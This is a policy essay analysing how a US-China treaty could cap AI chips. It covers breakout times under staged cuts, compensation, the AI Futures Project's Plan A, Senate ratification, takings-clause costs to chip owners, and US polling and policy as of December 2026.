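The leader takes the greatest risk at the final cut. It gives up only 3 million chips, fewer than at either earlier cut, but these chips protect it against cheating. After the cut, China would need as long as the United States to finish a forbidden run if it had no hidden chips, but with 660,000 hidden chips it would need 174 days and finish 115 days before the United States. The leader should therefore make this cut only when inspectors have accounted for nearly all of China's chips, or when the leader has a reserve.

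All these times assume that the forbidden run takes 10^28 operations. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which ban training above a set limit. One sets the limit at 10^24 operations, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. After the final cut, each side's breakout time would be 29 days with a limit of 10^27 and seven hours with a limit of 10^25. Cutting chips gives almost no warning of runs that small, so a treaty with a low limit has to rely on inspectors who watch what the chips are doing.

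### When should the cuts stop?

Each cut should depend on evidence as well as a date. The United States could refuse to continue if inspectors found a large undeclared site, if China turned them away, or if sales records showed many more chips than China had declared. China could refuse if the United States missed a deadline for handing over chips or kept installing new ones.

Better algorithms are another reason to stop. If, after the second cut, both sides learned a method that made training three times as efficient, the follower's breakout time would fall from 193 days to 64 and the leader's from 72 to 24. The leader's margin would shrink from 121 days to 40, even if neither side cheated. Growing chip stocks would also shorten these times, as *Agreements Have a Clock* shows, so new installations should stop from the start.

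If one side called a halt, both could freeze their stocks while they investigated. If they had not settled the matter after 30 days, each could return to the previous step's limit. Thirty days is well within the leader's margin until the final cut. After that, even a short investigation could let a cheating follower win, unless the leader had chips in reserve.

### What could China offer in return?

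The United States gives up the most and gets the least at the first cut, so that is the natural point for China to compensate it. Gradual compensation is safer than compensation all at once, because the United States can stop its cuts if China stops compensating it.

A limit on Chinese chip production is probably the most valuable compensation for the leader. If the treaty collapsed after the final cut and China could by then make 15 million H100-equivalents a year, it would finish the forbidden run in about 97 days. That rate is the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range for Huawei in 2030. At today's output of 1.1 million a year, China would need about 218 days, so holding it to that output would give the leader about four months' more warning.

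China would lose little from this now, because it cannot make many more chips anyway, but it would give up the self-reliance it has pursued for years. It would probably demand a limit on American supplies too, which would slow the leader's rebuilding. Nobody knows exactly how long a secret alternative would take. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the time China would need to make an H100-class chip under different conditions among its open research questions.

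China could also let the United States store its surplus chips instead of destroying them. If the United States kept 3 million in sealed storage after the final cut and needed 30 days to restart them, its breakout time would be 95 days instead of 289. A cheating follower with 660,000 hidden chips would need 174 days, so the United States could beat it by noticing the cheating within 79 days. But China's warning of an American breakout would fall by two-thirds, so China would want a smaller reserve. With 1 million stored chips, the United States would need 160 days, only 14 days less than the follower.

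Companies would rather keep using the chips. A treaty could exempt chips used only to serve customers, perhaps letting the United States keep 7 million of them on top of its 1 million. That would preserve much of the income and most of the American advantage in deployment. For China it would be worse than storage, because the chips would already be installed and powered. If the United States evaded the controls on their use, its breakout time would again be 36 days.

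China could also promise to stop the distillation of American models, a practice Anthropic complains about. In Gan's model, halving diffusion gained the leader almost three months. China would lose an important source of progress, but the promise would be hard to verify because inspectors cannot count stolen ideas the way they count chips.

Trade concessions could also be part of the compensation. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in motors, electronics and weapons. It announced sweeping export controls on them in October 2025, then suspended those controls for a year after Xi Jinping met President Trump. Reliable supplies would greatly benefit American manufacturers, and China would lose mainly leverage. But China could cut off supplies again in a day, whereas the United States could not quickly replace chips it had scrapped. Minerals or access to Chinese markets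 are therefore a fairer exchange for storing chips than for destroying them. None of this compensation would automatically reach the companies that own the chips.

The leader would also want a clause restoring its old limits after a breach. The United States, Britain and France used one in 1936, when they limited the guns on new battleships to 14 inches but allowed 16 inches if Japan refused to accept the rule. Japan refused, and the United States put 16-inch guns on two battleships it had designed to take either size.

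The Iran nuclear deal let a single participant bring back United Nations sanctions without risk of a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this power in 2025, but Russia and China have disputed the result. A similar clause restoring the leader's permission to own more chips would depend less on other countries' cooperation, but it would be worth little if the leader had already destroyed the chips, for example 7 million of the 8 million it was once again allowed to own.

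### Plan A

The AI Futures Project has worked out a different way to make an agreement reversible, called Plan A. It published the plan in July 2026, and Axios' *First look* (2026) covered it on the 9th. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and allow superintelligence only in 2040, ten years later than it would otherwise have arrived.

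The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and put all of them in data centres that each side could audit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the planners think they could trace 98.5% of existing chips. They calculate that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive.

Plan A lets the number of chips grow. Kokotajlo accepts that this makes a breakdown of the agreement more dangerous, because countries that were a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away with the chips of 2033. The plan would therefore make the new data centres easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its new ones in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending codes.

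If the deal collapsed, each country could seize the other's sites, and the owners would probably wreck their chips before leaving. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* explains that this is most likely at sites near the rival, because nobody would expect to defend them. Both countries would then fall back on smaller stores of chips, in proportions that reflect the balance before the deal.

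Kokotajlo says the United States would keep its lead in compute, but the lead would be much smaller. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* reports that in the scenario's 2040 the United States would have 35% of the world's compute and China 20%, while the United States would have 80% of the stored chips and China 8%. The US lead of ten to one would shrink to less than two to one while the deal lasted, and would return if both sides destroyed their new data centres.

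### Would anyone destroy the chips?

If they did not, the world could be in more danger than before the deal. Forethought calculates that compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes the final burst of AI progress about five times as fast. A burst that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040, so it might be over before inspectors noticed a violation.

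Forethought also doubts that a government would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, a country holds back from attacking because it expects retaliation. Under Plan A, the victim of cheating would have to start the destruction, knowing it would lose its own data centres too. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheat could quickly rebuild. By the 2030s these might be most of the economy.

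China would have less reason than America to act, because destroying the new data centres would cut its compute from about half of America's to a tenth. The arrangement therefore protects the leader better than the follower, so Beijing might refuse it.

Kokotajlo replies that the cost is deliberate, since a country should destroy the chips only to prevent something worse. He expects ordinary diplomacy to settle lesser disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan offers no procedure for settling them, and asks whether it amounts to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". In one episode of the scenario, American regulators want to ban a Chinese company's new training method, and the two presidents "bargain and threaten" until they agree.

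Either country could also use its power over the other's chips for unrelated ends. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's did, China might gain by destroying both countries' chips. Kokotajlo answered that he would welcome a better procedure, but that even this loose arrangement would improve on an uncontrolled race. That may be true for the world, but the leader would give its rival a new way to hurt it.

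Friedman adds that such vulnerable sites could tempt a country to strike first. A state that expected to lose its data centres might seize or sabotage the other side's first, or destroy them during a false alarm. Nuclear submarines reduce this temptation because they can survive an attack and retaliate. Forethought suggests that AI systems could carry out the destruction automatically once they detected a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but a mistaken detection could wipe out trillions of dollars of investment before anyone checked.

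Forethought leans towards the opposite approach of holding chips roughly constant and letting algorithms improve slowly. Countries could add chips later but would strongly resist tearing them down. The plan's co-author prefers to add chips because inspectors can guard them, whereas algorithms leak to secret projects. More compute also lets developers choose safer but less efficient methods. Forethought's argument seems stronger for the first few years, when nobody would yet know whether the two countries could destroy each other's data centres.

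### What the leader could not take back

Destroying new chips would restore the old balance of hardware, but China would keep everything it had learned from the methods companies published under Plan A. Forethought thinks that China, with its industrial strength, could plausibly win a race that began from that position.

Friedman argues that the features of Plan A most likely to attract China are the ones Washington would reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, discusses a similar argument, that China might accept equality in AI but never a treaty that made it permanently inferior. If so, he thinks, no terms may suit both sides unless the United States gets a lot of other things in return. He adds that many peace treaties looked just as impossible until the parties signed them.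 Kokotajlo says negotiators could adjust the terms in either direction.

The leader has to take the risk of a breakdown seriously. One of Plan A's authors estimates a 50% chance that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken within ten years, or about 7% a year. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors see only a 5% to 20% chance of Plan A, or something like it, happening.

Given these odds, the leader should first offer concessions that it can reverse. It could lift a limit on research in a day and return stored chips to use in weeks, but it could never make a published method secret again. Plan A, however, asks the United States to disclose its methods early, partly so that outsiders can spot dangerous research.

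A compromise might keep some secrecy and some openness. The plan's co-author estimates that publishing nearly everything would let secret projects use about 38% of all progress in AI. If only isolated auditors saw the training code and passed on their safety findings, the figure would be 24%, but the public and most governments would get about 40% of the safety-relevant information instead of 90%.

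## Could unequal limits win approval in the United States?

A deal that protected the United States from Chinese cheating would still need approval in Washington. The Senate has accepted agreements that required more of the United States than of other countries, but it has also voted twice to define the kinds of inequality it would reject. A cap on chips is also a problem because private companies own the chips and are still paying for them. The Trump administration opposes slowing AI down, so a cap would require either a new president or a change in the administration's position.

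### Treaty, law or executive agreement

The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty. If every senator votes, that takes 67 votes, more than either party has held since the 1960s, so a treaty needs support from both. The Senate can attach conditions to its consent, and for a chip treaty it might require the president to certify before each American cut that inspectors had accounted for China's chips.

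Congress can also approve an agreement by ordinary law. This takes a majority in each house, though opponents in the Senate can usually force a 60-vote threshold. Richard Nixon used this route for the SALT I limits on missile launchers. A 1961 law forbids the executive from significantly cutting American armaments without a treaty or an act of Congress. Commercial AI chips probably don't count as armaments, but chips the armed forces use might.

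A president can act without Congress, but the next president can undo the result at once. Barack Obama joined the Iran nuclear deal this way in 2015, and Donald Trump left it in 2018. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which made developers of the largest models report to the government, lasted 15 months. Presidents also have limited power over private property. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. An order to switch off millions of privately owned chips would probably face the same objection.

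Treaties are less durable than they look because presidents have left them without a Senate vote, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Trump did with the INF Treaty in 2019. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without a two-thirds vote of the Senate or a new law, but no court has tested the ban. A domestic law lasts longer, because only Congress can repeal it. If such a law imposed a chip cap, American companies might remain capped after the treaty collapsed, so the law should expire when the treaty does.

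Congress would have to pass such a law whichever route the president chose, because only Congress can provide money and inspectors would need a legal right to enter private data centres. After the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, Congress took 18 months to pass the law that let international inspectors into American chemical plants. A similar delay would be dangerous in a chip agreement, where a cheating follower might need only 145 days, so Congress should pass the law before the first cut. Friedman notes that state governments also influence the construction and power supply of data centres, and thinks an agreement needs domestic laws that can survive a change of president. Since the House has to vote on the money anyway, approving the whole agreement by ordinary law looks like the better route.

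In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that limits on what AI systems can do might also limit speech, which the First Amendment protects, and that no treaty can override the Constitution. But a cap on the number of chips applies regardless of what people use the chips to say, so it would probably be easier to defend in court than a rule about a model's answers.

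### What the Senate has refused

Senator Henry Jackson had attacked SALT I, but he proposed an amendment to the law approving it rather than trying to defeat it. The amendment asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to "levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior to" the Soviet limits. The Senate adopted it in September 1972 by 56 votes to 35, with the White House's support. It did not legally bind later negotiators, but in November 1974 Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed on a ceiling of 2,400 missiles and bombers for each side.

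Jackson's amendment applied only to the final levels, regardless of how much each side had to cut to reach them. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have required the Soviet Union to scrap about 250 launchers and the United States about 30. By the same test, a lower ceiling on AI chips for the United States than for China would fail, but an equal ceiling would pass, even though it would remove 94% of American chips in the earlier example.

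In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto climate conference, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The senators opposed any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would limit American emissions without scheduled commitments from developing countries in the same period. The Kyoto Protocol required the United States to cut emissions to 7% below their 1990 level but required no comparable cuts from China or India. Bill Clinton's administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

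A developing country could have met Byrd and Hagel's condition by slowing the growth of its emissions, without making equal cuts. In the four-step schedule from the previous section, the first cut takes 8 million chips from the United States and none from China, which looks a lot like Kyoto. China could meet the same condition by freezing its chip stock and chip production on the day the American cut began.

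In 1988 the Senate also approved an agreement that let poorer countries comply later, voting 83 to 0 for the Montreal Protocol. The treaty was good value for the United States, and DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had come to support international controls. Kyoto looked much more expensive, and businesses and unions strongly opposed it. A chip agreement would have a better chance if the companies that own the chips supported it.

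### Can a hawk sell it more easily?

Nixon had built his career on anti-communism, so he could visit China in 1972 with less fear of looking weak than a liberal president would have had. The economists Alex Cukierman and Mariano Tommasi explained this advantage in "When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?" (1998). Voters know too little to judge a policy by its details alone, so they also consider who proposes it.

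Suppose half of all possible deals are good for the country. A hawk and a dove would each sign 90% of the good ones, but the hawk would sign 10% of the bad ones and the dove 60%. A deal signed by the hawk is then 90% likely to be good, compared with 60% for one signed by the dove.

Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz applied the idea to arms control in "The Ratification Premium" (2018). They argue that doves can get agreements approved too, but must make more concessions, because they need endorsements from known hawks to reassure the public and the hawks can demand something in return, such as more military spending. Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks found a similar advantage for hawks in "Hawks, Doves, and Peace" (2019), a survey experiment in which Americans judged conciliatory moves by a hawkish president more favourably than those by a dovish one.

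The Senate's record on arms control treaties mostly fits this pattern. It approved Ronald Reagan's INF Treaty by 93 to 5 in 1988. It approved Barack Obama's New START nuclear treaty by 71 to 26 in 2010, after he promised about $85 billion over ten years for nuclear weapons facilities. Jimmy Carter supported a new missile and higher military spending while seeking votes for SALT II, but gave up on ratification after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

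A hawkish president's advantage may come partly from party rather than reputation. Most Democrats favour arms control, so a Republican president starts with their votes, while a Democrat has to win over Republicans. Reagan's treaty also demanded more of the Soviet Union, so its success is weak evidence that a hawk could win approval for terms harder on the United States. SALT I is a closer comparison, and even Nixon had to accept Jackson's amendment.

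A dovish president might have to fund missile defence or new chip factories to win senators' support for a chip cap. Some of this spending would undermine the agreement. More factories, for example, would let the United States rebuild its chip stock faster, which would reassure senators but give China less warning of an American breakout.

### When would the government owe compensation?

Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) reports that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending this year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is about $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025. The Next Web reported in October that, by Bloomberg's count, these four companies and Oracle have committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending. Those commitments include leases of up to 30 years,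 so a company could still owe rent on a data centre long after a treaty had forced it to empty the building.

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Two Supreme Court cases about mines show why the form of a chip cap would matter. During the Second World War, the government ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could go to more useful work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Court ruled that the government owed the owners nothing because it had not taken possession of the mines. But in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Court ruled that the government owed compensation for taking over coal mines to prevent a strike.

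The government would probably have to pay companies if a treaty made them hand over their chips. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay raisin growers if it made them give up part of their crop to support prices. Companies would have a weaker claim if they kept their chips but had to switch them off. A court would then consider how much the owner lost, what it could reasonably have expected when it invested, and what kind of rule caused the loss. Chip owners would be in a weaker position than landowners, because the Court has said that owners of movable goods should expect that new rules might make their property worthless. A short pause would also weaken their claim. Sealed storage controlled by inspectors falls between handing chips over and switching them off, and companies would certainly sue over it.

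Congress could pay the cloud companies even if no court required it to, and it might have to in order to get the votes. But this buyout would leave out some of the biggest losers. Tenants such as OpenAI and Anthropic would not be paid, and Nvidia would have no claim for the chips it could no longer sell. These companies would have good reason to fight the agreement however generous the buyout was.

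### How large would the bill be?

If 60% of this year's $740 billion in spending goes on chips and servers, and the United States adds the 18 million H100-equivalents estimated earlier, each H100-equivalent costs roughly $25,000. The stock has grown so fast that the average American chip is about a year old. If chips lose value evenly over five years, the average one has 80% of its value left, or about $20,000.

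| American stock | Cut | Chips idled | Value of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million (end of 2025) | Half | 8 million | $160 billion |
| 16 million (end of 2025) | To a ceiling of 1 million | 15 million | $300 billion |
| 34 million (estimate for the end of 2026) | Half | 17 million | $340 billion |
| 34 million (estimate for the end of 2026) | To a ceiling of 1 million | 33 million | $660 billion |

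A one-year delay more than doubles the cost. The largest figure is close to the $700 billion that Congress authorised for the 2008 bank rescue, after the House of Representatives had initially rejected the plan.

The price per chip could easily be wrong by half in either direction. The table also leaves out buildings and power equipment. If each idled H100-equivalent needs a kilowatt, and buildings and power equipment cost $12 billion per gigawatt, including them would add $96 billion for 8 million chips, unless the owners found another use for the facilities. Voters with retirement savings could lose much more from the fall in technology companies' share prices than from the buyout itself.

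For a temporary pause, the government might rent the chips instead of buying them. At an assumed $1.50 an hour each, renting 8 million chips around the clock would cost about $105 billion a year, so buying them for $160 billion would be cheaper if the pause lasted longer than about 18 months.

### Cheaper alternatives to a buyout

A tax deduction would cover only a small part of the loss. At the 21% corporate rate, deducting $160 billion saves companies about $34 billion. Many companies have already taken this deduction, because since 2025 they have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment as soon as they start using it. To cover more of the loss, Congress would have to offer a tax credit, which costs the government as much as a payment but attracts less attention.

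The government could instead stop new purchases and let companies use their existing chips until they wear out. This would need no buyout, but it would be slow because most of the chips are new. If installations stopped at the end of 2026 and every chip lasted five years, the American stock would fall from 34 million chips to about 29 million by the end of 2029 and 18 million by the end of 2030. The rest would wear out within another year, leaving none unless the treaty allowed replacements. Companies would still lose the growth they had planned, and some would owe money on contracts for chips and buildings they could no longer use.

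Owners of the chips still permitted could help pay for the rest, since scarcity would make their chips more valuable. Congress did something similar on a smaller scale in 2004, when it agreed to pay tobacco growers about $10 billion to end their production quotas and charged the cost to tobacco companies. A levy of $1 an hour on 8 million permitted chips would raise $70 billion a year and pay for the other 8 million in a little over two years. Customers who rent the chips would bear much of the cost.

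Limits on research use would be the cheapest option. Chip owners would keep their hardware and could rent it to customers, so they would have little basis for claiming compensation. Most of the loss would fall on companies that want more compute to develop new models. But these limits would not lengthen breakout time, as the first section showed.

A combination seems the most affordable. Research limits could start first, some of the later cuts could come from retiring worn-out chips, and the government could reserve its money for chips that must be removed before they wear out.

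### Policy in December 2026

During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese government uses "AI". It is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

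The administration has also ruled out expanding the talks. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, who wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Sharing these methods could build some trust, but neither side would learn how many chips the other has.

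Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how this will work. The Commerce Department had tightened China's access to chips only days before the meeting, and Bessent said afterward that American companies needed to keep their technological lead. The two presidents plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when tariffs will probably be the main subject.

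Trump has repeatedly rejected a slowdown. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Trump answered the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

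Reports of Trump's speech to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen differ on one word. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) says he opposed any "robust" regulation of AI. A Turkish report, Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), says "globalist" instead. "Robust" would cover strict domestic rules as well as treaties, while "globalist" seems aimed at international control. He would presumably oppose a chip treaty under either wording.

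At home, the administration relies on voluntary promises. On 29 September Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. For now the auditors are meant to examine the companies' own controls, though auditors might one day help check compliance with a chip agreement.

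The strictest proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's November article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. The bill would restrict what American companies develop whether or not China did the same. It has not become law, and Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

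None of these measures caps how much computing power the United States or China may have. The closest is tighter export controls, which limit only China.

McBride and Thierer welcome dialogue but think it would be foolish for the United States to accept binding limits on its AI industry, because authoritarian governments would ignore the limits and use the time to catch up. They also doubt that any government would let outsiders examine its models and data closely enough to check compliance, though counting chips needs less access. Their first argument, which Dodge and Hochberg share, is harder to answer, but a clause ending the American limits after a Chinese breach would partly answer it.

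### What do Americans want?

In a late-September poll of 2,140 adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76% thought it was too fast, as did 54% of Republicans. Only 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI, but 39% trusted neither party to do a good job, so neither party has an obvious advantage on the issue.

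In the same poll, about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect American workers. Slightly fewer than half gave competition with China the same importance, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

Support for caution weakens when the United States might lose its lead as a result. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet respondents were split on whether slowing down was acceptable if it meant potentially falling behind, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to stay ahead. People who want AI to slow down therefore won't necessarily support a treaty that cuts American chips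 more than Chinese ones.

Distrust of China would make such a treaty harder to sell. *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (YouGov, 2026) reports that 28% of Americans considered China an enemy in late November and another 32% thought it unfriendly. Many also underestimate the American lead. *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* (Seth, 2026) describes a Pew survey in which more than a third named China as the leader. Someone who believes that will struggle to see why the United States should make the deeper cut.

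### Which terms could a president defend?

A lower ceiling for the United States than for China would be the hardest term to defend. It fails Senator Henry Jackson's test, that a treaty should not set lower limits for the United States than for its rival, and opponents could explain the problem in one sentence. Congress approved Nixon's unequal missile limits, but those did not stop any American programme. A president today, by contrast, would be giving up chips that companies want and are still buying.

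An American cut would be nearly as hard to defend if China had no obligation in the same period, even if China's turn came a year later. Allowing advanced chip sales to China, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would, would also meet strong resistance, since Washington has just tightened its export controls. A governing council where China had an equal vote would meet strong resistance too, because it is close to the global governance that Kratsios rejects.

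An equal ceiling is easier to defend because supporters could point to the equal limits, but it requires a far larger cut from the United States than from China. Opponents would point out that America was giving up 15 million chips and China 1 million. That argument could be effective, since Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim found in "The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences" (2017) that Americans judge trade policies partly by whether their own country gains more than the other. The president could cite inspections and a Chinese production freeze as what the United States would get in return for the 15 million chips.

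"Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design" (2013), by Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve, reports survey experiments in the United States and three European countries. Support was higher when an agreement cost less, included more countries, shared the costs by a familiar principle of fairness and imposed a small penalty on countries that missed their targets. These results may not carry over to a rivalry between two powers, but they suggest that a treaty would win more support with a simple rule and clear consequences for cheating.

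The polling evidence best supports presenting a cap as a way to keep AI under human control, with China under the same limit and open to inspection. Even this evidence is indirect, because the polls asked people about their priorities and did not test how they would respond to a treaty after hearing its opponents. Protecting workers is an equally popular aim, but a president who used it would have to explain the lost construction jobs at data centres. Arguing that the United States should cut more because it has more chips is much riskier, since the Senate voted 95 to 0 against similar reasoning about emissions.
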